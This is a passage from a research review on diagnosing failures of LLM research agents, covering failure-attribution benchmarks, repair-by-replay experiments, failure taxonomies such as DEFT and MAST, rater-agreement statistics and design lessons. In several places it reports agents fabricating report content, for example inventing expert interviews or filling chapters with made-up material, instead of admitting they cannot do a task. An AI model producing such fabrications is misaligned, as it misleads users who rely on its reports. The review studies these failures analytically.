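The annotators of Who&When were told in their guidelines to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake and then one of its mistaken steps. They didn't apply the formal definition or rerun anything. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the labelled runs and judged 14 labels uncertain, including seven where the marked step had no clear error. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so much of its apparent inaccuracy may come from the labels.

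A judge's accuracy also depends on how the failure step is defined for it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies runs in which an agent fails by leaving something out. The labels mark the step where the agent gives up, but judges tended to choose an earlier cause. Explaining this convention to one judge raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another. Always choosing the last step was more accurate, at 88% and 67%.

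TraceElephant's definition also differs from how it was applied in practice. It places the decisive error at the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. An agent with turns left can usually go back and search again, so a literal reading would put most decisive errors near the end. Yet in two of the three systems the labels cluster near the beginning, so the annotators must have considered what the agent was likely to do rather than what it could still have done.

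In TraceElephant, planners and orchestrators were responsible for 18% to 29% of failures, depending on the system, and agents that browse the web or edit code were responsible for roughly half. The first figure is not the share of planning failures, because a browsing agent that sends a hopeless query has also planned badly, and an orchestrator that misreports its evidence has made a synthesis error. The labelling rules also lower the planners' share, because a planner's mistake is attributed to the verifier if the verifier was supposed to catch it.

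Automatic judges may also undercount planning errors because they are worse at finding errors made early in a run. In Magentic-One, one of TraceElephant's systems, the judge found only 8% of decisive errors in the first third of a run but 52% of those in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, while a late failure usually leaves more obvious evidence, such as a contradiction or an error message.

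### How often do suggested repairs work?

*DoVer* divides a failed run into separate attempts wherever the agent made a new plan, and uses a language model to propose a faulty step in each. To test each proposal, it edits the plan or instruction at that step and reruns the system from there. In Magentic-One, these edits turned 18% of failed attempts on AssistantBench questions and 28% on GAIA questions into successes. On math problems in a different system, the rate was 49%.

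These percentages measure how often the whole procedure repaired a run, not how often the diagnosis was right. A correct diagnosis can fail the test if the run contains a second fatal error or if the agent ignores the edited instruction. Ma and colleagues count a run that still fails against the diagnosis only if the agent carried out the edit. They could confirm or refute 30% to 60% of the diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis can also pass by luck, and a simple success rate includes runs that would have recovered without the edit.

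Canale and Soulis compared correcting steps in 62 failed runs from a simulated shop with repeating the original actions at the same steps. Corrections by the best-scoring model, Grok 4.7, led to success in 55.8% of continuations, 51.3 percentage points more than repeating the actions did. The smallest gain among the 13 models was 32.3 points, and five of the runs could not be repaired by any model. The differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. The high repair rates may not carry over to research, because the shop has exact records and the study kept only runs that rarely recovered without help.

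Their results also show that a model can often agree with others on which step caused a failure without being among the best at repairing it. In 87% of runs, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models, the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth for successful repairs. Knowing that the agent went wrong at a search, for example, is of limited use without a better query.

TraceElephant changes the input at a suspected step and reruns only the next three steps, because longer reruns bring in more random variation and problems elsewhere in the system. This raised exact-step accuracy by three points, but it can't show that the corrected run would have ended in a right answer.

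### Why research agents are hard to replay

Before changing anything, Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action and check that each result matches the original exactly. Replays of a research agent on the live web would often fail this check. If a statistics office publishes a revised table between the original run and the replay, the agent may succeed because of the new table rather than the correction.

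Researchers can save the original results, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that a successor to Who&When describes doing so. Saved results are enough to restore the run up to the correction, but the agent may then send a new query that has no saved result. A fixed collection of documents, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, avoids this problem because researchers can run any new query against the same material, but the experiment then no longer covers failures caused by the live web.

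Many commercial models hide some of their reasoning, so a researcher who restarts an agent partway through a run can restore the messages and search results but not everything the model had worked out from them. The restarted agent may interpret the same pages differently even without a correction. Comparing the corrected run with one that repeats the original action accounts for some of this, because both runs lose the same reasoning. But the researcher still can't see a mistake in the hidden reasoning. If the agent decides there that 2011 was a full year, the trace contains only a query for 2011. Replacing the query may repair the run, but the researcher won't know whether the agent overlooked the word "full" or misread the date.

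A good correction late in a run may fail because the agent has too few turns left to use it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 31% of the continuations ran out of budget.

A correction can also reveal too much information. Replacing a vague query with "*Halcyon* passengers 2012" gives the agent the ship's name and the year, so the run may succeed even if the vague query did not cause the failure. Canale and Soulis limit this by deleting explanatory text from the replacement action. But a search query can itself reveal information, so for research agents the corrected query should contain only what the agent could have known at that step.

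## How failure taxonomies are built and how far to trust them

Finding the step that ruined one run explains only that run. To learn which kinds of failure are most common, researchers sort many failures into the categories of a taxonomy and count them. The counts depend on how the researchers defined the categories, and they are less reliable if other people or models would classify the same failures differently.

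DEFT, the Deep Research Failure Taxonomy, is a useful case because its paper, *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, describes every stage of its construction. Its 14 categories come from about 1,000 reports by research agents. The paper also introduces FINDER, a benchmark of 100 report-writing tasks. For FINDER, seven experts added requirements on length, scope and format to the prompts of DeepResearch Bench and wrote scoring checklists with 419 items.

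### From 1,568 concepts to 14 categories

The researchers used grounded theory, a three-stage method from sociology that derives categories from the data instead of from a theory chosen in advance.

For open coding, five language models from different companies read the runs and named the failures they saw. Each kept a codebook, a list of concepts with short descriptions, and added a concept only if nothing on the list fitted. The list started with three seed concepts. One of these, "failure to understand requirements", became one of the final 14 categories with almost the same definition.

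The five models produced 1,568 entries. On one group of runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 named 477 concepts and Grok 4 named 29, so the raw count depends heavily on how finely a model divides concepts. To merge the entries, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. When two concepts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, a language model decided whether to combine them. The researchers also dropped concepts that rarely appeared, which keeps the list short but could remove a rare but serious failure. Successive rounds cut the list to 149, then 68, then 51 concepts.

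During axial coding, the researchers grouped the concepts into 14 categories over three rounds. In each round, three experts independently labelled a sample of 24 or 54 runs, then spent about five hours settling their disagreements and revising the definitions.

**Selective coding.** The researchers sorted the 14 categories into three core ones: reasoning, retrieval and generation.

They then labelled 36 runs by two agents that had not been used to build the taxonomy. No new category appeared, and they concluded that the taxonomy had reached "theoretical saturation". This is a weak test. A type of failure that occurs in a share $p$ of reports has a $(1-p)^{36}$ chance of being absent from 36 random reports, which is 16% if it affects one report in 20. Some categories are also broad enough to fit almost any failure. "Deficient analytical rigor", for instance, covers vague language, missing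 practical details and overconfident conclusions.

The failure reports used in the coding had problems too. A model wrote one for each run, and the paper prints an example by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini wrongly labelled "Obsidian Bases", a core plugin released in 2025 for the note-taking app Obsidian, as an agent's invention. It also labelled two dates in July 2025 "future events", although the paper appeared that December. Gemini was probably relying on older training data. A coder that checks recent facts this way will mistake some of a research agent's most useful findings for fabrications.

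*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) works in the opposite order. Experts first read complete runs, including the code and data files, and built the categories themselves. The researchers then built an automated judge to label all 800 runs. This takes more human labor, but it keeps a model's blind spots out of the initial categories.

### Measuring agreement

Two raters who agree on 80% of cases may be reading carefully, or they may both be giving the most common label nearly every time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

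$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels.

Suppose two raters label ten failures as planning or synthesis. They both choose planning for five and synthesis for three, and disagree on two, so $D_o = 0.2$. Of the 20 labels, 12 are planning and 8 are synthesis. If one draws two of the 20 labels at random, the chance that they differ is

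$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 12 \times 8}{20 \times 19} \approx 0.505,$$

and $\alpha = 1 - 0.2/0.505 \approx 0.60$. Now suppose they both choose planning for eight failures and again disagree on two. Raw agreement is still 80%, but 18 of the 20 labels are planning, $D_e$ falls to 0.189, and alpha is −0.06. The raters have given no sign that they can recognize a synthesis failure.

In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two LLM judges labelled 360 runs. One label, "wrong reasoning", means that a team of agents combined its evidence incorrectly, which is close to an answer-synthesis failure. The judges agreed on this label 80% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.17.

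DEFT's published alphas are much higher. They compare human experts with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two agents left out of the construction.

| Agent | Reasoning | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| WebThinker | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

These figures cover the three core categories. The calculation used 14 items, apparently one for each narrower category, but the paper pools them and gives no alpha for any narrower category on its own. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experts and Gemini agree on what counts as rigid planning or failed integration.

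Pooling categories can also raise alpha. If raters mark one category as present in 90% of reports and another in 10%, each choosing the reports at random, alpha is about 0 within each category. Across both categories, the raters agree on 82% of labels and half of all labels are "present", so alpha is about 0.64. It is higher only because both raters know which category is common. DEFT's labels are probably yes-or-no judgments for each category, and if so, part of the published agreement may come from this effect.

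DEFT's largest category, fabrication, may be among the hardest to label. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for four kinds of failure in transcripts of agents working together. They agreed least on fabricated values (kappa 0.398), which the paper attributes to raters setting different thresholds.

### Do agents understand the request?

The DEFT paper's abstract says that agents struggle "not with task comprehension but with evidence integration, verification, and reasoning-resilient planning". The paper's own failure distribution provides little support for this claim.

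| Core category | Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (28.14%) | Failure to understand requirements | 10.55% |
| | Lack of analytical depth | 11.09% |
| | Limited analytical scope | 0.90% |
| | Rigid planning | 5.60% |
| Retrieval (33.10%) | Insufficient information acquisition | 16.30% |
| | Information handling deficiency | 2.26% |
| | Information integration failure | 2.91% |
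| | Information representation misalignment | 2.91% |
| | Verification failure | 8.72% |
| Generation (38.76%) | Redundant content | 2.51% |
| | Poor structure | 2.26% |
| | Deviation from content specifications | 10.73% |
| | Deficient analytical rigor | 4.31% |
| | Strategic content fabrication | 18.95% |

Misunderstood requirements are more common than failed verification, nearly twice as common as rigid planning and more than three times as common as failed integration. The three problems in the headline outnumber misunderstandings only when added together, at 17.23%. Even that comparison reverses if one counts "deviation from content specifications", which covers reports in the wrong format or style, with misunderstood requirements. The paper links the two, and together they make up 21.28%.

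The two largest categories, fabrication and insufficient information acquisition, together account for 35.25%. A more accurate summary would be that these agents look up too little and invent too much. But FINDER's tasks encourage fabrication. One requires interviews with five to eight industry experts, and another requires a bibliometric analysis of databases the agent couldn't open. An agent that can only search the web should say that it can't do these things. The share of agents that make something up instead is useful to know, but it would probably be lower for tasks they can carry out.

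### The cosine score

The paper also converts failure counts into scores in which higher is better. If $E_i$ is the number of errors in core category $i$ and $|D|$ is the number of tasks, the score is

$$S_i = |D| \cos\!\left(\frac{E_i}{|D|} \cdot \frac{\pi}{2}\right).$$

With 100 tasks, an agent with no errors scores 100 and an agent with 100 errors scores 0. The formula makes sense only if $E_i$ is at most 100, so it presumably counts the reports with at least one failure of that kind. The researchers made the curve flat near the top to avoid exaggerating differences between agents that rarely fail. The curve also makes agents that fail fairly often look better than they are, since an agent with errors in 29 of 100 reports still scores 89.80.

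One can run the formula backwards to recover the counts, which appear in parentheses below.

| Agent | Reasoning | Retrieval | Generation | Printed average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 89.80 (29) | 97.23 (15) | 89.80 (29) | 72.89 | 92.28 |
| O4-Mini Deep Research | 93.54 (23) | 75.01 (46) | 45.40 (70) | 71.32 | 71.32 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.54 (23) | 82.71 (38) | 20.28 (87) | 65.51 | 65.51 |
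| AFM | 41.15 (73) | 57.50 (61) | 18.74 (88) | 36.86 | 39.13 |

If Gemini's three scores are right, its printed average of 72.89 is wrong. A single misprinted score doesn't explain the gap, because no replacement score that would give that average corresponds to a whole number of reports. Gemini ranks first whether we use the printed average or recalculate it from the scores, but its lead over O4-Mini is 1.6 points in one case and 21 in the other. AFM's average is also wrong, by a smaller amount.

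The pooled distribution is a poor guide to any one agent. Reasoning failures make up 28% of the total, but 40% of Gemini's failures (29 of 73) and 16% of Kimi K2's (23 of 148). The counts also don't match FINDER's checklist results very well. MiroFlow had the highest checklist pass rate, 72.19% with English prompts, although its scores imply generation failures in 90 of 100 reports. The two measures may capture different qualities, or the failure labels may be too strict.

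### MAST and the problem of hindsight

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy from UC Berkeley, covers systems in which several agents work together. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Many later taxonomies started from MAST, including DEFT, which drew on it for its seed concepts. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the original validation found a kappa of 0.77 for agreement between MAST's LLM annotator and human experts.

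*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents diagnosed faults in cloud software. A run could receive several labels. The last two rows of the table come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which reports on the same three models.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
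| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification in failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification in successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |

Comparing failed runs with successful ones is better than counting labels in failed runs alone. For example, step repetition appeared in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs. An engineer who looked only at failed runs might have tried to remove a behavior that is harmless or even useful, since checking a system twice is often sensible.

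Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure. Part of this link follows from how the label is defined. When an agent checks and accepts a wrong conclusion, the check is incorrect by definition, but an equally careless check of a correct conclusion may go unnoticed. A judge that doesn't know the outcome would give a fairer comparison. The article also uses the label inconsistently, listing it first among the "fatal" flaws and later among those from which agents can recover.

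MAST fits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and hold private information, much like a user agent dealing with content agents. Three MAST modes, including step repetition and loss of conversation history, have no counterpart in the paper's own taxonomy. Other modes change meaning because the same act can be loyal to one party and a failure toward another, as when a content agent withholds a document on its site's instructions.

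### One behavior, several labels

The next table applies the published definitions of four taxonomies to the ferry question and the Maren Island report. PING is Zhan and colleagues' scheme, and the last column uses Yu and colleagues' labels.

| Behavior | Kind of failure | DEFT | MAST | PING | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the word "full" | Planning | Failure to understand requirements | Disobeying the task specification | Intent | No specific label |
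| It repeats one search six times | Planning | Rigid planning | Step repetition | No label | Ineffective query, or detour or loop |
| It stops after finding only the figure for 2011 | Planning | Insufficient information acquisition | Premature termination | Intent | Stopped too early |
| The statistics office's search tool leaves out the row for 2012 | Retrieval | No label | Information withholding, if the tool is an agent | No label | No label |
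| The report gives a rise in house prices that no source mentions | Synthesis | Strategic content fabrication | Incorrect verification, if the agent checked it | Grounding | Unsupported synthesis |
| The report says in one place that fares fell and in another that they rose | Synthesis | Information integration failure | Incorrect verification, if the agent checked it | No label | Neglected contradictions |

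The word "retrieval" causes the most confusion. In the second column it means a failure by the source, but none of DEFT's five retrieval categories describes that. Insufficient information acquisition is a planning failure, because the agent didn't look, and the other four mostly concern what the agent did with the material it found.

Whether planning or synthesis accounts for more failures in DEFT depends on how its categories are grouped. Planning accounts for 33.35% if it includes misunderstood requirements, limited scope, rigid planning and insufficient acquisition. Synthesis accounts for 40.06% if it includes fabrication, deficient rigor, failed verification and the three categories about handling, integrating and presenting information. The rest are failures of formatting, structure, repetition and shallow analysis. But failed verification could also count as planning, because the agent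 skipped a search it should have made. Moving it raises planning to 42.07% and lowers synthesis to 31.34%.

Many failures also fit several categories. The paper's example of rigid planning, a report on corrosion inhibitors by Perplexity's agent, shows insufficient acquisition and fabrication too. The agent couldn't reach the databases it needed, but it kept to its outline of 11 chapters and filled them with material it made up.

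### When raters agree on the answer but not the reason

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) measured how much this overlap matters. The study concerns math problems, not research agents, but its main category also fits the ferry question. In a "compositional collapse", a model notices a required part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it, as when an agent writes "first full calendar year" in its notes and then uses 2011.

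Twelve models attempted the problems in 11 languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled their 1,546 failures. About half (50.1%) showed evidence of more than one category. The program gave each failure a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse was the most common failure for all 12 models when it was tested first, but "reasoning drift" was the most common for 11 of them when it was tested first instead. Across all possible orders, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

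Native speakers then reviewed 179 of the transcripts. They agreed with Sonnet almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932) but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer was a collapse (0.093). The disagreement about collapses seems to be due at least partly to Sonnet's prompt. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.659 on the cases where both gave a definite label. When Sonnet received the instructions that the humans had used, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same cases. The original prompt had a wider definition of collapse and an instruction to look for evidence of every failure, which may have encouraged Sonnet to find some.

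The disagreements also exposed errors in the benchmark. In two problems about spotted puppies, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots on most of the puppies. The models correctly solved the problems as translated, but Sonnet often labelled the result a collapse. Sonnet found 1.81 times as many collapses as the humans did overall, and 1.17 times as many when the round containing these problems is excluded.

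Beesetty tested one homemade taxonomy, so the exact figures won't apply to DEFT or MAST, but the same checks would, and they take little effort. Researchers can reverse the order of the tests, report how often labels overlap, have people label a sample, and read the cases behind any systematic disagreement. Judging by DEFT's published figures, its developers have done only part of the human labeling and none of the other checks.

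Several recent studies are more cautious about giving each failed run a single label. *Ask Your Advisor* records every MAST mode present in a failed run and one primary mode, but doesn't treat either as the cause of the failure. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduces MAST to four categories. Three people labelled each of 536 runs, and a fourth could overrule them. Even with only four categories, agreement on the primary category was moderate (kappa 0.62), and in 21% of runs the fourth person's labels differed from the combined labels of the first three.

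### Why the shares don't compare

If a type of error makes up a small share of an agent's failures, that doesn't show the agent is good at avoiding it, because the share also depends on how many other errors the agent makes. Suppose two agents each misunderstand 20 of 100 requests, but one makes 40 other errors and the other makes 180. Misunderstandings are a third of the first agent's failures and a tenth of the second's. DEFT's 10.55% for misunderstood requirements may be low partly because the agents made so many other errors.

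**The unit differs between studies.** DEFT's percentages are shares of all failures and add up to 100. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports incorrect verification in 66% to 94% of failed runs, but a run can have several labels, so the percentages for different labels need not add up to 100. The same paper also gives a figure of 9.1% for incorrect verification, which seems to come from MAST's original data. Other studies count steps, claims or reports. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) note in *Annotrace* that researchers build a new labelling tool for every study of agent failures and haven't settled on the smallest unit to label.

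Agreement also depends on the unit being labeled. In *How2Everything* (2026), a study of written how-to instructions, alpha was only 0.307 for the location of the first serious failure. Agreement was higher on the agent runs in TraceElephant, where, before any discussion among annotators, Chen and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step.

**The choice of tasks and categories limits which failures a study can find.** Zhan and colleagues chose many of their questions because agents had hallucinated on them, so a high rate of hallucination is expected. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed discussions between agents and found that most problems lay in correcting errors and reaching decisions. A single research agent has no other agents to reach a consensus with,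 and DEFT has no category for failing to reach one.

**Planning failures are hard to identify from the final report alone.** If the Maren Island report has no passenger figure for 2012, a judge that sees only the text can't tell whether the agent or the source was at fault, and will probably blame the agent. Traces can also reveal errors that never reach the text, so a study of traces will tend to find more failures than a study of reports from the same runs.

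**Judges disagree with each other.** In *MAESTRO* (2026), judge models given the same inputs and definitions attributed the same failures to different causes. On the Data Agent Benchmark, switching to a newer judge raised the share of incorrect plans by 11 percentage points, more than many of the differences papers report between agents. Using several judges only partly helps. The four main judges in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* all chose exactly the same step in only three of 57 runs. They split into two model families, one that tended to pick early steps and one that tended to pick late steps or gave no answer. Two judges from the same family may agree because they share a bias.

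Human labels are a check on a model's labels only if the human didn't start from the model's suggestion. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 between a human and an LLM reviewer, but describes them as human–LLM agreement, not as proof that people agree with each other. A second annotator, who had seen neither the earlier labels nor the model's output, labelled 150 failures as a separate test.

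Comparisons within one study are much safer, because the tasks, definitions and judge stay the same. They can still mislead if the judge treats one agent differently, for instance because the same company made both.

### Do profiles from 2025 still hold?

DEFT's agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o in OpenManus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MiroFlow. Its categories should stay useful longer than its percentages. The planning categories still apply to newer models, since GPT-5.6 Luna relied on snippets and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped too early.

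The percentages are unlikely to stay the same as agents change. Failure profiles already differed widely between agents of the same period, as the recovered counts for Gemini and Kimi K2 show. In tests by Sebin and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b lost track of the conversation in 24% of runs, while Gemini 3 Flash never did. Switching from the first model to the second would eliminate that failure and raise every remaining failure's share of the total, even if none of them became more common.

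Stronger models' failures may be easier to classify. Gemini 3 Flash had about half as many failure modes per failed run as gpt-oss-120b. In Beesetty's study, 38.7% of failures by models with at least 10% accuracy fitted several categories, compared with 62.6% for the weakest models. If this pattern extends to research agents, a single label will describe failures in late 2026 better than it did in 2025. But there will be fewer failures to count. If an agent gets 92 of 100 questions right, there are eight failures to classify, and relabelling one changes a category's share by 12.5 percentage points.

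## What the failure counts imply for agent design

Studies of agent failures often end with advice to developers. The argument behind the advice usually has this form:

1. This kind of failure is the most common.
2. This component produces it.
3. Therefore, improving this component will help most.

Zhong and colleagues reasoned roughly this way when they called for better planning and synthesis in user agents. But beyond the two premises, the conclusion also assumes that the possible repairs take about the same effort and work about equally often, and that a repaired run then succeeds.

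### Which failure is largest, and where it starts

The most common failure depends on what a study measures. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) found that deep research models cover only about half of the queries needed to find the requested information, and concluded that search breadth is the bottleneck. DEFT's largest failure category is fabrication, which suggests agent designers should improve answer writing first.

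On 24 of the tasks in DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues scored the material that each of seven models had retrieved, then scored the finished reports in the same way. For the best model, Qwen3.8 Max, the breadth score was 49.4% for the retrieved material and 44.4% for the report. If the model had kept everything it retrieved, the report would have scored only about five points higher. The other 50.6 points were already missing when the model started to write. This favors improving search over writing, but only for coverage, because the score doesn't penalize invented claims.

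The second premise can fail because an error often starts in an earlier component than the one where it becomes visible. When a searcher's invented claim reached the final report in Hirsch and colleagues' study, a more careful orchestrator would have repeated it too, unless it checked the source page. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) argue in *VeriTrail* that developers of systems with several writing steps need to find the unsupported claims in the final output and also to know where each one probably entered.

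Even if both premises are true, the size of a category only limits how much a repair can achieve. Suppose a category contains $n$ failed runs. A repair removes the error in a share $r$ of them, and a share $s$ of those runs then succeed. The repair also breaks $b$ runs that used to succeed. The net gain is

$$G = n\,r\,s - b.$$

Failure counts supply only $n$.

### When the largest category is the wrong one to fix

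Suppose a team runs its agent on 1,000 questions and gets 240 wrong answers. The team sorts the wrong answers into three categories and thinks of one fix for each category. All the numbers are invented.

| | Poor choice of sources | Stopping too early | Ignoring a restriction in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs ($n$) | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Repair | Retrain the model to plan better | A second model checks the evidence before the agent may stop | A second model compares the answer with the question |
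| Runs in which the repair removes the error ($r$) | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| Share of those that then succeed ($s$) | 50% | 62.5% | 80% |
| New correct answers | 18 | 30 | 24 |
| Correct answers lost ($b$) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Net gain | 14 | 24 | 20 |
| Work required | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week |

Poor choice of sources causes half of the failures, but retraining to fix it brings the smallest gain and takes the longest. The stopping check brings the largest gain. Retraining would match that gain only if it removed the error in about 47% of the affected runs instead of 30%. A team with only a week should build the answer check, which addresses the smallest category of failures.

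The value of $s$ is low for poor sources because the error comes early, and an agent that now goes to the statistics office can still copy the wrong row or run out of turns. Real values may be even lower. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, the comparable figure was 27%.

Repairs also affect each other. Retraining leaves 18 runs in which the agent now finds the right source but still answers wrongly. Suppose that in 10 of them it ignores a restriction. If the answer check is already in place, it will correct six of those 10, and the gain from retraining rises from 14 runs to 20. The best order of work can therefore change after each repair, so the team has to recount the failures each time.

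### Plans the agent can revise

A common response to planning failures is to have the agent keep an explicit record of its research. *PANINI-DR* (2026) separates this record from the searching, reasoning and calculation. For the ferry question, the agent might record that the *Halcyon*'s starting date is still missing and that the passenger count depends on it. *PANINI-DR* also describes two related designs. IterResearch rebuilds the model's context at every step around a developing report, and SLEUTH sorts progress into facts, hypotheses and open questions.

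A record helps an agent that loses track of what it still has to find, but it can also preserve a mistake. If the agent records the *Petrel* as the permanent replacement, every later step will start from the wrong ship. *DeepRewind* (2026) presents a system for this problem that tracks the agent's developing conclusions in a graph, tries to predict which ones are premature, holds those back, and can return the agent to an earlier point.

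DeepRewind raised recall by an average of 3.6 percentage points and precision by 3.1 across several models and two benchmarks. Both increases matter because an agent can easily raise recall alone by reporting more. The gains were slightly larger for GPT-4o when the researchers gave it supportive, contradictory or distracting evidence at the start (about 4.2 points for recall and 4.7 for precision). These improvements are modest, and GPT-5.4 with DeepRewind still found only 40.3% of the reference findings on one benchmark and 35.6% on the other. Sun and colleagues' plan revisions likewise raised the agent's reward much less than they improved its plans.

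### One agent or several

Delegation is a more drastic change, in which a lead agent divides the question among sub-agents that search at the same time and return summaries. This is attractive for research because each sub-agent has a fresh context and can follow its own subject. Such systems are hard to judge, though, because they usually do more work than a single agent. For example, Claude Mythos 5 scored higher on BrowseComp with several agents, but that result doesn't show whether a single agent with the same total budget would have done as well.

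*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single-agent and multi-agent systems that use the same number of thinking tokens (the text a model generates while reasoning). Single agents matched or outperformed multi-agent systems on questions that require several connected steps, across several model families.

The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $A$ be the correct answer, $S$ the sources that a sub-agent reads, and $M$ the message it writes from them. Then

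$$I(A; M) \le I(A; S),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than its sources do, and it may reveal less. If a sub-agent reads the port authority's page and reports only that "the *Petrel* replaced the *Corvina*", the lead agent can't recover the *Halcyon* from that message.

The theorem limits what information is available, though, and a model doesn't use everything in its context. A short, accurate message may be more useful than the long page it came from. In *DeepResearch-Slice*, deleting irrelevant text raised a small model's score considerably. Whether delegation helps therefore depends on whether the sub-agents discard noise or evidence, which can't be determined from the inequality.

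*PACE* (2026) reviews several other controlled comparisons that also give little support to multi-agent designs. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks and found that the benefit of using several agents shrinks as the underlying model improves, and turns negative when the baseline passes roughly 45%. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate, in which agents respond to each other's answers, with a simple majority vote. Across 23 models and 5,500 runs, debate often did no better than voting when both generated the same amount of text. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that reaching consensus used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting one model correct itself, with no gain in accuracy.

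Much of this evidence concerns agents that all work on the same question. Research systems more often give their agents different questions, so the debate results apply to them only loosely. Kim and colleagues' threshold is more relevant because their tests involved tools, but it is an average over particular tasks. The leading agents score far above 45% on BrowseComp and around 50% on DRBench Pro's reports. These scores are not enough to conclude that delegation is useless for short answers and harmless for reports.

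A simple calculation shows why the answer can vary. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) asks whether a fixed budget is better spent on one strong agent or divided among many. It assumes that, within a limited range, an agent's advantage over guessing grows as a power of its computing budget, $x^\beta$. In the simplest case, $N$ independent agents each receive $B/N$ of the total budget $B$ and take a majority vote on a yes-or-no question. The strength of the vote, relative to its random variation, is then proportional to

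$$\sqrt{N}\left(\frac{B}{N}\right)^{\beta} = B^{\beta} N^{1/2 - \beta}.$$

Dividing the budget among several agents helps if $\beta$ is below 1/2, when extra computing does little for a single agent, and hurts if $\beta$ is above 1/2. This assumes that the agents' votes are independent. In practice, agents that share a model also share many of its mistakes, so the case for dividing the budget is weaker.

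Delegation can also create failures that a single agent can't have, such as the broken hand-offs in Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' study. A team that adds sub-agents to widen the search should therefore check what the sub-agents return as carefully as what they find.

### When to stop, and what to reward

*AgentGA* (2026) shows how much an agent can lose by stopping early. In its 16 machine-learning competitions, an agent writes programs and receives a score for each attempt. A single agent was allowed 180 attempts, but in 14 competitions it stopped before using 90% of them, after a median of 22.5. The full system asks each agent for only three new attempts and keeps starting new agents, which raised the median to 240.5. The full system ranked higher than the single agent in 12 competitions, lower in three, and equal in one.

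The paper attributes the advantage to continuing the search, not to using many agents, and notes that the comparison did not use equal amounts of computing. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit from an outside rule for when to continue, without building an elaborate team of agents. But it is harder for a research agent to tell whether another search is worthwhile, because it doesn't get a score after every attempt as agents in the competitions do.

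An agent could decide when to stop by how much new information each search brings. tianpan.co's engineering guide *Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping when fewer than 10% of the facts from the latest search are new. This would prevent many loops, but it could also stop the agent one step too soon. If the statistics office's page repeats 19 facts that the agent already has and adds the passenger count for 2012, only 5% of its facts are new, even though the agent needed that count. A better rule would also check whether any part of the question is still open. The earlier results on sufficiency checks suggest that a second model will sometimes get this wrong, so anyone who adds such a rule should count the answers it breaks.

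Developers can also train the model itself to make better decisions at individual steps. A reward based only on the final report gives the same credit to a good query and a later bad decision to stop. *Thomson* (2026) describes a two-stage method to avoid this. In the first stage, the model starts from the beginning of a saved run and receives a reward for its next decision about planning, retrieval, condensing its context, or reporting. In the second, it carries out whole research tasks and receives a reward based on the report's quality.

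Training an agent on single steps before whole tasks is sensible, but rewards for single steps can reinforce the wrong behavior, as WebExplorer-8B's bonuses for format and tool use may have done. Measuring what the first stage contributes would require training a second model only on whole tasks, with the same total compute, and comparing the two.

### Replacing only the writer

The most useful evidence on synthesis comes from an experiment that changed only one component. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) presents an audit called ClaimProbe and a report writer called ClaimWriter.

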